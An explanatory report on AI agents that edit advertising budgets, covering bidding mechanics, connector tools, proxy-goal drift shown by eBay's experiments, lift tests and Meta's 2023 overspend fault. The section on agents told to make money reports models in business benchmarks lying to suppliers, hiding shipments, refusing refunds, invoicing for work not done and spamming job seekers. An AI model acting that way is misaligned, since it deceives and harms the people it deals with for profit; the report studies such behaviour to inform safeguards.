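# Human approval and reversible changes for AI agents that control advertising spend

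## What an AI agent can change in an advertising account

Businesses buy advertising on Google, Facebook and Instagram through self-service accounts. The advertiser writes the ads, describes the audience and sets a budget, and the platform shows the ads and charges the advertiser. For years, people made every change by hand on the platform's website or wrote scripts to do it. An AI agent, which is a model that carries out a task by choosing its own steps and calling software tools, can now do the same work. Claude and ChatGPT both work this way when a user connects them to an advertising account.

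AI agents could read advertising accounts before they could change them. In October 2025, Google released software that lets agents read accounts. *Explaining MCP*, a reference article in the trade publication PPC Land, reports that on April 29, 2026, Meta became the first major platform to let outside agents create and edit campaigns (Rijo, 2026). Because agents can spend real money through such edits, vendors and advertisers have added safeguards such as human approval, campaigns that start paused, spending limits and logs. How useful these safeguards are depends on what an agent can access in the account and how each change affects spending.

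### The levels of an account

An advertising account contains campaigns, each with an objective, such as sales or website visits, and often a budget. Each campaign contains groups of ads, which Google calls ad groups and Meta calls ad sets. A Google ad group typically links search keywords to the ads that should appear for them, while a Meta ad set holds the targeting and schedule. Each group contains ads, with their text, images and video. A setting at a higher level applies to everything below it, so one edit may affect a single ad or several hundred.

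A budget can apply to an ad set, a campaign or several campaigns. On Meta, an advertiser can give each ad set its own budget or set one for the whole campaign. Meta distributes a campaign budget among the ad sets in real time, as its *Advantage Campaign Budget* describes. In Google's API, a budget is a separate object that several campaigns can share, so an agent that raises one campaign's budget may also raise it for others.

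### From auction to bill

An advertising account spends money through auctions. Whenever a user's search or scrolling creates a slot for an ad, the platform runs an auction among the advertisers who want it. Depending on the campaign, the winner pays when the ad is shown or only if somebody clicks on it. Nobody can set bids for millions of slots by hand, so advertisers state a goal and leave the bidding to the platform. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical goal of getting as many conversions as possible for at most $1,000 total and at most $5 each. A conversion is any action the advertiser has told the platform to count, such as a purchase or a sign-up.

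The bid strategy is the rule that turns the goal into bids. Meta's options include getting the most results the budget will buy, holding down the cost per result, capping each bid, and keeping return on ad spend (ROAS) above a set minimum. ROAS is the revenue credited to ads divided by their cost.

Balseiro and colleagues, who work at Google Research, model the bidding in a form short enough to write down. For each auction the platform predicts a value *v*, roughly the chance that this person converts times what a conversion is worth. It then bids

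*b* = *k* × *v*, where *k* = (1 + *λ*) / (*μ* + *λ*).

Here *μ* is a continually updated weight on the budget, which rises when spending gets ahead of plan, and *λ* is a similar weight on the return target, which rises when the ads cost more than the value they bring in. If only the budget is limiting bids, *λ* is zero and *k* is 1/*μ*, so overspending lowers all bids together. The formula holds for auctions where bidding the true value is the best strategy, and other auctions need a correction. Bidding stops when the budget runs out, but pacing systems tolerate small violations of the return target.

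The bid depends on *v*, which depends on what counts as a conversion. Suppose a shop's multiplier *k* is 0.5. A shopper comparing prices has a 4% chance of making a $50 purchase, so *v* is $2.00 and the platform bids $1.00. A casual reader has a 0.4% chance, so the platform bids 10 cents. If someone changes the goal from purchases to newsletter sign-ups, valued at $10 each, the two bids swap. The shopper has a 2% chance of signing up, so the platform bids 10 cents, while the reader has a 20% chance, so it bids $1.00.

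The shop's money now goes toward reaching readers instead of buyers, although nobody has changed the budget. An alarm on total spending would probably not go off, because *μ* steers the total back toward the same budget. A return target would not help either, because the platform calculates the return from the same redefined values. Meta prevents the most direct form of this mistake by not letting advertisers edit a campaign's optimization goal once its ads have run. An agent would have to build a new campaign with the wrong goal and move money into it, which would give a person more to notice.

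### What a daily budget permits

A daily budget is an average, so platforms can exceed it on days when they expect good traffic and spend less on others. According to Google's *About spending limits*, most campaigns can cost up to twice the average daily budget on any one day, and up to 30.4 times that budget in a month (365 days divided by 12). A $10 budget thus permits $20 in a day and $304 in a month. If the ads exceed a limit, Google doesn't charge for the excess. In its example, a campaign receives $23 worth of clicks in a day and the advertiser pays $20. Campaigns billed per conversion have only the monthly limit.

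Meta's *Ad Set Budget Sharing* states that Meta may spend up to 75% over the daily budget on a good day, but no more than seven times the daily budget in a week. It also describes an option that lets ad sets share up to 20% of their budgets with each other. With that option on, a $10 ad set can spend ($10 + $2) × 1.75 = $21 in a day and ($10 + $2) × 7 = $84 in a week. Meta's *Budgets*, updated a month later in November 2025, still gives the daily margin as 25%. The 75% figure is safer to plan around because it matches an in-product notice, which Jon Loomer's *Increased Budget Flexibility* quotes as part of a change Meta was rolling out. ChatGPT now carries ads too, and OpenAI's *Daily budgets* likewise defines the budget as an average over a week.

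An agent that misreads these rules may take $190 of spending on a $100 daily Google budget for a fault and "fix" a campaign that is running normally. If an agent raises a $100 daily budget to $1,000 by mistake and the change stands for a full day, the advertiser could owe $2,000 on Google or $1,750 on Meta. Google still paces a $10-a-day campaign that runs only on weekdays toward $304 a month, about $14 per weekday, so an agent that switches off weekends to save money may save none. A lifetime budget on Meta is a firmer limit, because Meta will not charge more than that amount over the whole run unless the advertiser changes the delivery settings.

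Frequent changes can cause problems, at least on Meta, whose system has to learn the best bid again after a budget change. Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling* advises advertisers who must make changes to limit them to two or three a day, early in the day. Google product manager Tal Akabas, however, said in October 2026 that new targets or budgets on steady campaigns cause no learning period (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period*).

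### One request, from prompt to live change

To act on an instruction such as "move budget to what works", an agent needs a connector, which is software that gives it a fixed set of tools for an outside system. Most advertising connectors present their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. According to Rijo, a shared protocol is attractive because it reduces the number of links needed between a dozen AI applications and a dozen data sources from 144 to 24.

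The AI application requests a list of tools from the connector, which returns each tool's name and the arguments it accepts. Read tools only fetch data, while write tools change the account. Connector makers can label their tools as read-only or destructive. An application might use these labels to run a read-only tool from a trusted source without asking, and to stop for confirmation before running a destructive one (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). The labels are only hints from the maker, though, and a write tool mislabelled as read-only can still change the account.

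The agent first uses a read tool to fetch each campaign's cost and conversions for, say, the past 30 days. The user did not define "works", so the agent has to choose a measure, and reported return on ad spend (ROAS) is the obvious candidate. Suppose campaigns A and B each have a budget of $100 a day, and A shows a ROAS of 6 while B shows a ROAS of 2. The agent decides to raise A's daily budget to $150 and cut B's to $50.

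The agent then calls a write tool. Civic's *Meta Ads* lists 42 tools in a third-party connector, including `update_campaign`, which changes a campaign's name, status, budget or schedule. Google's own connector has no equivalent because its write tools cover only assets and labels (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets*). To make these changes on Google Ads, the agent would have to go through another vendor.

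Whether a person sees a tool call before it runs depends on the application. The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the prompt. It adds that a human should always be able to deny a call, but "should" in a technical standard is a recommendation that developers can ignore.

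The connector then turns the call into a request to the platform's programming interface, using the authorization the user gave when connecting the account. Google counts money in micros, or millionths of a currency unit, and Meta counts dollars in cents, so $150 is 150,000,000 on Google and 15,000 on Meta. The number sent is usually the new total, so an agent that tries to add $50 to a $100 budget by sending the equivalent of $50 would cut the budget to $50.

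Google's interface can check such a request without executing it (a dry run), and by default it carries out a batch of budget changes only if all of them are valid. Other vendors' software may not keep this all-or-nothing protection. Base44's *Bulk update Google Ads campaign budgets* documents an interface, still in beta, that applies each entry separately and reports which ones failed. If the increase for A succeeds and the cut for B fails, the user who asked to move money has raised total spending from $200 to $250 a day. Either way, any change the platform accepts is live, meaning it immediately affects a running campaign and its spending.

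### Three layers of automation

The platform's own bidding system runs both before and after the user gives the agent an instruction. It sets the bid in each auction, spreads the budget over the day and the month, and on Meta moves money between ad sets if the advertiser has turned that on. It works within a budget, a target and a goal that someone else chose and that it cannot change.

AI assistants built into an ad platform's interface can change an account. Google's Ads Advisor reached English-language accounts in December 2025, and at a May 2026 event Google introduced Ask Advisor, a broader assistant that combines it with several sister products (PPC Land, 2026). Ads Advisor answers questions about performance, suggests keywords and images, and applies changes. Those changes require the user's review and approval, according to *Google's AI advisors* (Taylor, 2025). Google's current help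 page keeps that requirement and makes the user responsible for checking each suggestion. The early product seems to have done less than announced. A tester in Search Engine Land found that it gave instructions but could not change campaigns itself. *Meet Ask Advisor, your new AI-powered collaborator* (Google, 2026) describes the newer assistant setting up a campaign from just the request "find new customers for my hair care products".

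Outside agents such as Claude and ChatGPT reach an advertising account through a connector. What they can change varies widely, depending on the connector's write tools and the user's permissions. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* works with any compatible agent and offers tools to create and edit campaigns, ad sets and ads; Meta (2026) also lists deletion. Microsoft and the ad-technology company Adform launched read-only connectors in mid-2026. An outside agent can also combine account data with information from other systems, such as profit margins or a client's email, and work across many accounts in one conversation.

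An assistant inside an advertising interface can still enter a wrong budget, and a person in a hurry can approve it. Frederick Vallaeys, whose company Optmyzr sells both an assistant and a connector, argues in Search Engine Journal's *What Happens To PPC When You Stop Managing Google Ads* that such assistants are "safe by construction" because they can use only the controls that exist. This overstates their safety, since those controls include the budget field. His argument about outside agents is stronger. He wants limits in the connector itself, because the model may not follow a spending limit written into a prompt.

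### The changes, ranked by consequence

Some of the edits that write access allows could do far more damage than others. The table ranks actions from least to most possible damage, starting with reports, which change nothing.

| Action | Effect on spending | What a mistake can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report | None | A wrong answer that somebody may act on |
| Label | None directly | Confusion, or worse if a script selects campaigns by label |
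| New paused campaign | None until activation | Clutter, and bad settings that lie in wait |
| Bid | Changes the price offered in auctions | Overpriced or lost traffic, within the budget |
| Budget | Moves the bound on spending | Up to twice the new daily figure per day on Google |
| Activation | Starts spending from zero | Every unchecked setting takes effect together |
| Bid strategy | Changes the rule behind all the campaign's bids | Weak results that may take days to show |
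| Conversion goal | Redirects bids toward different people | Normal-looking spending on the wrong result |
| Removal | Stops spending | Loss of the campaign and everything in it |

The order of the lower rows is debatable. Removal comes last because it can be final. The `delete_campaign` tool in Civic's connector, for example, permanently deletes a campaign with all its ad sets and ads. But removal also stops the spending, and somebody soon notices that the ads are gone. A changed conversion goal can misdirect a month's budget before anyone looks, so a business that depends on one large campaign might fear that more than removal. Scale can also change the order, since a bad bid across 400 ad groups matters more than a $5 budget error. Settings with unremarkable names can change it too. Pacing on Meta can be turned off by changing one field, and Meta then enters every eligible auction at the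 full maximum bid, which may exhaust the day's budget by noon.

### Two kinds of error

An agent can take an action that does not match what the user asked for. Vallaeys, in Search Engine Journal, describes an agent that confuses campaigns with ad groups and builds dozens of new campaigns when the user wanted a few ad groups. Similar errors include setting a budget in the wrong unit and making a batch of changes that only partly succeeds. Anyone who compares the change with the request can catch these errors, provided they look in time and know that a micro is one millionth of a currency unit.

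An AI agent can carry out budget changes correctly while serving a slightly wrong goal. For example, it may move budget to the campaigns that work, but judge them by reported return on ad spend (ROAS), which can include sales that would have happened without the ads. A capable agent makes this worse because it pursues the wrong measure quickly. If it cuts the weaker-looking campaign's budget by 10% a day, only 23% is left after two weeks. Customers also often buy days after they click, so recent figures understate a campaign whose buyers are slow to decide. *Building an AI agent for ad management* (Newman, 2026) lists this conversion lag among the difficulties of building an agent that advertisers can trust. A person who checks each of the fourteen cuts against the reported numbers will find no reason to refuse any of them.

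## eBay's search advertising tests and the slightly wrong goal

The return that an advertising dashboard shows can be far from the advertiser's actual return, and in 2012 eBay measured the gap by turning off some of its search ads. Its algorithms were bidding on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations and sent the search engines new instructions every day. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) describes what happened. The three economists had posts at eBay's research lab, and *Econometrica* published their paper in 2015.

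The eBay experiments separate reported return on ad spend (ROAS) from incremental return, which is easy to confuse with it. Reported ROAS depends on which sales the advertiser credits to ads, and eBay credited an ad with everything a user bought within 24 hours of clicking on it. Incremental return is the revenue that would not have come without the ads, divided by their cost. Suppose a shop spends $100 on ads and credits them with $800 of sales, but $750 of that came from people who would have bought anyway. The reported ROAS is 8 and the incremental return is 0.5. An ordinary dashboard shows only the reported ROAS, because nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the ad.

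### Switching off the ads

eBay began with brand keywords, meaning searches that contain its own name, such as "ebay shoes". In March 2012 it stopped buying ads on these searches on Yahoo! and Microsoft's MSN, and kept buying them on Google. Clicks from MSN to eBay fell by 5.6%. Most of that was seasonal, though. After Blake and colleagues adjusted for the trend on the other search engines, the loss was 0.5% of all clicks, too small to tell apart from zero. People who had been clicking on the ad clicked on the free result below it. The paper's headline figure of 99.5% is the share of all clicks that eBay kept; of the paid clicks alone, it lost about 1.5%.

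In a follow-up test on Google in July 2012, eBay's traffic from Google fell 3%, but the test had no comparison group, so some of the drop may again have been seasonal. In January 2013, eBay switched off brand ads in half of Germany's 16 states and found no measurable effect on sales.

The result is not very surprising, because someone who types "ebay" is already looking for eBay. Searches such as "used gibson les paul" were a harder test. For these, eBay stopped all bidding in 68 of the 210 US market areas for 60 days and used the other 142 for comparison. Sales credited to the ads fell by more than 72% in the test areas, but total sales hardly changed. The whole program of non-brand ads added an estimated 0.66% to sales, with a standard error of 0.55 percentage points, so the true effect could have been zero.

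Free search results made up for fewer of the lost clicks this time, about 42%. (One sentence in the paper describes the 42% as newly acquired clicks, but its arithmetic and later discussion imply that 58% were new.) An earlier Google study had found that 89% of paid clicks were incremental. A new click may not bring a new sale, because a shopper may go back and forth between Google and eBay several times before buying once. When paid visits fell by 1%, visits from free search rose by 0.5% and direct visits by 0.23%.

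The ads brought in new customers and raised purchases among people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. The ads had almost no effect on people who bought more often, and those people accounted for most of the advertising spending.

Blake and colleagues then calculated the return as an analyst without an experiment might, by relating revenue to ad spending across regions and days. This gave a return on investment of 4,173%, or 1,632% after adjusting for region and date, whereas the experiment gave −63%. The correlation is misleading because advertisers pay for search ads by the click. When more people want to buy things, more of them search and click, so spending and sales rise together even if the ads have no effect.

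The −63% comes from a short formula:

return on investment ≈ *β* / (1 + *β*) × *R* / *S* − 1

Here *β* is the proportional effect of the ads on sales (0.0066), *R* is eBay's yearly US revenue ($2,881 million) and *S* is its yearly spending on the ads ($51 million). The first two terms multiply to an incremental return of 0.37, meaning each dollar of advertising brought in 37 cents. To break even, the ads would have had to raise sales by about 1.8%. The experiment only just ruled that out, with a 95% confidence interval for the return on investment of −124% to −3%.

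That last step is the weakest part of the paper. eBay would not let the economists publish its real spending, so the $51 million is an outside estimate based on a leaked monthly figure. If eBay had spent half as much, the same effect on sales would mean a return of −26%, with an interval reaching well above zero. The calculation also leaves out what new customers bought after the test. The finding that credited sales collapsed while total sales barely changed does not depend on the spending estimate or on those later purchases.

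### How far eBay generalises

eBay is a famous company that ranks at or near the top of the free results for its own name. Blake and colleagues expected their results to hold for other large brands but perhaps not for small or new ones, which a searcher may never find without an ad. Competitors matter too. If a rival buys ads on a company's name, that company may lose customers by not bidding. eBay saw no such behaviour after it stopped.

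Edmunds.com, a car-shopping site with weaker free rankings than eBay, ran a similar test and lost half of its paid traffic when it turned off brand ads, according to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019). The review also reports that 11% of firms whose competitors did not regularly bid on their names dropped their brand ads in response to eBay's results, apparently without running their own tests. Some may have cut ads that worked. A later study by Simonov and Hill, cited in *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps* (2025), found that paid search ads took about 37.8% of a brand's free search traffic. The amount of waste varies a lot between companies, so an advertiser can't assume that eBay's −63% applies to it.

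The best recent evidence comes from *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023, revised April 2026), which used 2,226 randomized experiments on Meta's platforms to test how well "last-click" figures predict the conversions a campaign caused per dollar. Last-click figures credit a purchase to an ad the customer clicked on in the previous seven days. They explained 19% of the variation between campaigns, so a campaign that looks three times as good as another on the dashboard may be worse.

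Last-click figures were more reliable for judging only whether a campaign's return cleared a threshold. Gordon and colleagues found that decisions made this way disagreed with the experiments in 12% to 20% of campaigns. A manager who uses the dashboard to decide which campaigns to keep will therefore usually be right. An agent that keeps moving money toward the campaign with the highest figure depends much more on the ranking of campaigns and the size of the gaps between them, which the dashboard measures poorly.

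### Why the optimiser finds the wrong people

Reported ROAS is a measurable proxy for added profit. An automated bidder raises it most easily by targeting people who are already about to buy.

Suppose a shop sells a $50 product, and the platform credits an ad with any purchase that follows it. One person has just searched for the shop's name, and she has a 20% chance of buying if she sees the ad and a 19% chance if she doesn't. Another person has never heard of the shop, and the ad raises his chance of buying from 0.5% to 2%. The ad adds $0.50 in expected sales for her and $0.75 for him. But the platform multiplies the price by the chance of a purchase after the ad, so it values her at $10 and him at $1. With the bidding formula that Balseiro and colleagues describe and a multiplier of 0.5, it bids $5.00 for her and $0.50 for him, which is ten times as much for the person the ad affects less.

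Nothing has malfunctioned here. The platform predicts purchases accurately, and the formula never subtracts the purchases that would have happened without the ad.

The problem gets worse when an agent chooses between campaigns by their reported return, which is the incremental return plus credited sales that would have happened anyway. A campaign can rank highest because its ads work well or because it reaches many loyal customers, and the agent selects for both. The more strongly it favors high reported returns, the more of its budget goes to campaigns whose reported return is far above their incremental return. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target.

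Practitioners describe the same drift in Performance Max, Google's campaign type that automates most choices about where ads appear. Cochran (2026) explains in *Higher Ad Costs, Slower Growth, Wrong Leads* that searches for a company's own name are usually the cheapest to win, so Performance Max quickly moves toward them unless the advertiser excludes them. A campaign meant to find new customers then becomes the kind of brand advertising that eBay switched off.

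### Five budget moves

An agent with permission to edit budgets can produce this drift on its own. Suppose a shop spends $1,000 a day on two campaigns. Campaign A, which might be ads on searches for the shop's own name, has a budget of $200, a reported ROAS of 8 and an incremental return of 0.5. Campaign B has a budget of $800, a reported ROAS of 2.5 and an incremental return of 2. The user asks the agent to move budget to what works, and the agent moves 20% of B's current budget to A five times. In this example, each campaign's returns stay constant as its budget changes.

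| Moves made | A's daily budget | B's daily budget | Reported ROAS | Incremental return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | $800 | 3.60 | 1.70 |
| 1 | $360 | $640 | 4.48 | 1.46 |
| 2 | $488 | $512 | 5.18 | 1.27 |
| 3 | $590 | $410 | 5.75 | 1.11 |
| 4 | $672 | $328 | 6.20 | 0.99 |
| 5 | $738 | $262 | 6.56 | 0.89 |

After *n* moves, the reported ROAS is 8 − 4.4 × 0.8ⁿ, which rises toward 8, and the incremental return is 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.8ⁿ, which falls toward 0.5. From the fourth move on, the ads bring in less new revenue than they cost, even before the shop pays for the goods. After the fifth move, the ROAS on the dashboard is 82% higher than at the start.

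In practice, A's reported ROAS would fall as its budget grew, because only so many people search for a shop's name each day. An agent comparing reported ROAS would stop moving money to A once A no longer looked better than B. Diminishing returns would therefore limit the drift but not reverse it, because A could lose more than half of its reported ROAS and still look better than B.

The agent can make the same five moves over a month or in a morning. Suppose the campaigns spend evenly around the clock and the owner checks the shop's total sales every Monday. If the agent makes one move a week, the first costs the shop $240 a day in new sales, or $1,680 by the next check. If it makes all five between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. on the first Monday, the shop loses about $807 a day from then on, or about $5,600 by the next check. The larger drop is easier to see in the sales figures, but an agent that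 acts hourly makes its last four moves on almost the same data as its first. Weekly moves leave some time to collect evidence, and the cost of slow detection depends on whether anyone uses that time.

This failure is typical of a competent agent pursuing a proxy for the real goal, because each step looks like good work. The campaigns exist, the amounts are in the right units and the total stays at $1,000, so a validity check and an account spending limit would both allow the changes. A person asked to approve a budget move sees a return of 8 next to one of 2.5, and reading the same dashboard more carefully would not change their decision.

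A common safeguard, limiting how much any budget can grow in one change, might block the first move. Taking 20% from B raises A's budget by 80%, which would exceed a limit of, say, 50%. The agent could still make the same shift in smaller steps.

### Are plain mistakes the commoner danger?

Someone who runs advertising accounts might object that agents mostly do damage in cruder ways than pursuing a slightly wrong goal. They might add a zero to a budget or build campaigns nobody asked for, and on this view safeguards should deal with those errors first. No one seems to have published a count of either kind of error in accounts run by agents, so the objection is hard to settle directly.

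Good evidence shows that agents make plain mistakes when they handle money. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. Every model had some runs that went off track because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. Newer models run a harder version of the business much more profitably, but Andon Labs, which runs the test, noted in September 2026 that models still misremember prices "all the time". An agent managing an advertising account could easily misremember a budget in the same way.

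The evidence about wrong goals comes from advertising accounts rather than AI agents. Cochran reports that about 90% of the accounts her agency audited had not dealt with brand searches in Performance Max. She also estimates that 80% to 90% optimise toward leads and phone calls without telling the platform which were spam and which became customers. These are rough figures from an agency that sells help with such problems, and companies that ask for an audit may have worse accounts than average. Even if the true shares were half as high, many advertisers would be giving their software a poor goal.

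Plain mistakes are probably more common than wrong goals if we count separate incidents, but a wrong goal affects every decision an agent makes in the account. A mistake like an extra zero tends to show up in the next bill, whereas eBay's search ads looked excellent by the usual measures until the company turned them off. Better models should make fewer plain mistakes, but they won't correct a user's badly chosen goal unless they question it, so wrong goals will likely account for a growing share of problems over time.

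### Agents told to make money

One possible solution is to give the agent a goal closer to the real one, such as profit. Several groups have tried this with AI agents. In 2025, for *Project Vend*, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to "generate profits" by stocking popular products.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* defines the goal more precisely. Each model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible. The prompt tells the model it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". Suppliers may try to cheat the model, and unhappy customers ask for refunds.

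Some models made a lot of money in ways that no honest business would want. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes three models released that autumn. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7's notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made up the number.

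Each of these actions helps the bank balance, which is the only goal in the prompt. A supplier's trust and a customer's willingness to come back don't count once the year is over. But models didn't have to cheat to do well. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, and never lied. Opus 5.5 considered joining price cartels about thirty times and always refused, while its predecessor, Opus 5, had proposed or joined one in all six of its competitive games. A model's training seems to matter at least as much as the wording of its goal.

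The suppliers and customers in that test were simulated. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a real-world test in which seven models each got $300, a computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". Over 72 hours they made no revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and spammed them. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Financial pressure may make such behaviour more likely. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations at ETH Zurich in which losing money could change which tools an agent chose, often for the worse.

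Andon Labs' test *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, bears more directly on advertising. Three models each started five real businesses and competed to make the most profit. Each business had $1,000 and 77 hours, and the rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). All 15 businesses lost money. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and spent only $65 per business on ads, but it came first with the smallest average loss, $89.

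According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, Astra had calculated that doing nothing would give the highest profit. Andon Labs attributed this more to pessimism than to data. Astra's caution worked out in the test, but a new business that never advertises may never find customers, and 77 hours is too short to show that effect. An advertising agent told to maximise this week's profit could reach the same conclusion and cut the ads that bring in next month's buyers. Reported ROAS credits ads with sales that would have happened anyway. A profit target corrects this only if somebody measures those sales, and its deadline can distort the agent's choices in a new way.

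### Testing the goal with a holdout

The safeguard against a slightly wrong goal is an experiment like eBay's, which platforms call a lift test. The advertiser or platform randomly picks a holdout group of people or regions and shows them no ads. Everyone else can see the ads as usual, and the difference in purchases between the groups shows what the ads added.

Suppose a shop has an audience of one million people and shows no ads to 100,000 of them, the holdout group. The holdout group makes 1,000 purchases, a rate of 1.0%. The other 900,000 people make 9,900 purchases, a rate of 1.1%. At the holdout group's rate they would have made 9,000, so the ads added 900. If each purchase is worth $50 and the ads cost $45,000, the incremental return is 1. The dashboard might credit the same ads with 3,600 purchases and report a ROAS of 4. The calculation has to include everyone eligible to see the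 ads, because the people who saw them may be the keenest shoppers.

Even with a million people, the 95% confidence interval for the incremental return runs from about 0.35 to 1.65, so the ads could be losing a lot of money or making some. Ads usually have small effects, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. A shop whose ads reach 50,000 new people a week would need 20 weeks to reach a million. eBay, with its enormous traffic, ran its test for 60 days and still got a wide interval. Many small advertisers would learn very little from a lift test on a single campaign.

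The main cost of the test is the sales lost in the holdout group, which depend on how well the ads work. In the example, ads for the 100,000 people held out would have cost $5,000 and brought in $5,000 of sales, so the shop breaks even if it keeps the unspent money. With an incremental return of 2, the shop would give up $10,000 of sales to save $5,000. If the ads do nothing, it saves $5,000 and loses no sales. An advertiser doesn't know beforehand which case applies, which is why eBay limited its test to about 30% of regions. Gordon and colleagues also count engineering and operational work among the costs, and say that advertisers are reluctant to test every campaign.

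Agents can now set up these tests themselves. Meta's *A/B tests and conversion lift studies* lists connector tools for creating a lift study and retrieving its results, so an agent that can move a budget through the connector can also test whether the move makes sense. The connector also offers A/B tests, which compare versions of advertising. If an agent runs an A/B test without a group that sees no ads and scores it by credited sales, it could pick a version only because it reaches more customers who are already loyal.

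An agent can use one lift test to correct later dashboard figures for a while. In the five-move example, the test would show that A's true return is one-sixteenth of its reported ROAS and B's is four-fifths. An agent that multiplied each reported figure by its ratio would get 0.5 for A and 2 for B, and would move money from A to B. But the ratios go out of date, and the agent's own budget changes can make them wrong by bringing in different customers.

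Gordon and colleagues propose training a model on past experiments to predict the incremental return of untested campaigns from their settings and results, including last-click figures. The model explained 88% of the variation between campaigns, against 19% for last-click figures alone. When trained on only 50 experiments, it explained 37%, so the method suits platforms better than single advertisers. It explained 72% for advertisers with no experiments in the training data, and its accuracy fell by 21 percentage points when predicting across campaign years. Amazon uses a version of the method, and Meta independently developed a similar one.

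A predicted return is still a proxy, although a much better one, and an agent that optimises it hard could find campaigns for which the prediction is too high. The advertiser also has to trust a company that earns more when the advertiser buys more ads. A regional test avoids that problem. eBay turned off its ads in 68 areas and counted the sales in its own records.

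## Meta's overspending fault of April 2023 and the speed of loss

A lift test takes weeks, which is acceptable when an error wastes a little money each day. But on Sunday, April 23, 2023, a fault in Meta's own automated bidding system used up many advertisers' daily budgets before they woke up. No outside AI agent was involved, but an agent's mistake could drain an account in much the same way.

### What failed

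Meta reported that the fault began at 1 a.m. Pacific time (4 a.m. Eastern), in a status notice reproduced in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023). AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?*, which draws on more than ten advertisers, puts the overspending at roughly 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. Eastern. Meta temporarily shut down its Audience Network, which shows ads in other companies' apps. It marked the fault as resolved at 7:40 p.m. Eastern, according to MediaPost's *System Glitch Causes Significant Facebook Advertising Overspend*.

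Meta's sales representatives told advertisers that the fault came at least partly from web-to-app optimisation, a newly promoted option for campaigns that span an advertiser's website and app. AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch* adds that cost caps, which hold the price of a result below a figure the advertiser sets, stopped working, and that bidding errors caused nearly worthless ad slots to sell at very high prices. Meta's own explanations were brief. It blamed "a problem with an automated system" in a message quoted in Search Engine Land's *A catastrophic Meta bug caused overspending, higher-than-average CPA’s*, and a spokesperson spoke of "miscalibration" in Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers*.

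The bidding formula from Balseiro and colleagues suggests how losing one control could produce such prices, although it comes from Google's research and not Meta's software. When an advertiser combines a huge budget with a tight cost target, the budget weight *μ* is close to zero, and the target weight *λ* provides nearly all the restraint on bids. With *μ* = 0.01 and *λ* = 1, the multiplier *k* is about 2. If the software loses the target and *λ* drops to zero, *k* becomes 100 and every bid rises about fiftyfold. If many advertisers' bids jumped this way at once, they would also push up each other's prices.

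The data from that day fit a rise in ad prices better than a rise in the number of ads shown. Silicon Republic reported that Triple Whale, an ecommerce data company, found ad spending at about 2,300 US shops was 147% above a typical Sunday. Triple Whale put the day's spending at $3.7 million and noted that clicks stayed flat. If both figures describe the same shops, the excess was about $2.2 million, or $950 per shop.

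Estimates of the total overspend started in the tens of millions of dollars. Two weeks later, AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* described a total in the hundreds of millions as likely. At $950 per shop, about 105,000 shops would have to be affected for the total to reach $100 million. That is possible on a platform with millions of advertisers, but only Meta has complete figures.

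### One account's Sunday

One advertiser who showed his data to AdExchanger had a daily budget of $50,000 and usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday. At 9 a.m. on the morning of the fault, he found frantic messages from his agency. The account had already spent $60,000 that morning, with almost no conversions or site traffic.

That averages $10,000 an hour over six hours, almost 100 times his normal rate. He said that spending $5,000 on a Sunday would have made the company look for a cause the next day, but at that rate the account passed $5,000 in half an hour.

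The daily budget did work as a limit. At the time, Meta could exceed a daily budget by up to 25%, so it could charge this advertiser up to $62,500, and it had already charged 96% of that. A woman who sells homemade clothes online had a $10,000 budget and lost $12,500, exactly the permitted maximum. Both cases support Meta's statement to Gizmodo that it had no evidence of exceeding anyone's daily budget by more than 25%. Other advertisers reported spending two or four times their budgets, though some may have been comparing the bill with their normal spending. Meta now allows itself a 75% margin, so the same $50,000 budget would permit a loss of $87,500.

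Advertisers had set such high budgets because they relied on cost caps to control spending. Suppose a company will pay at most $20.80 per purchase. On an ordinary day, ads bring in few purchases at that price, so the company spends little. If a celebrity praises its products on television, thousands of people may want to buy them, and the company wants its ads to keep running. Spending the whole $50,000 at that price would bring in at least 2,403 purchases. Advertisers therefore set budgets at 10 to 20 times what they expected to spend, and Meta encouraged high budgets combined with cost caps.

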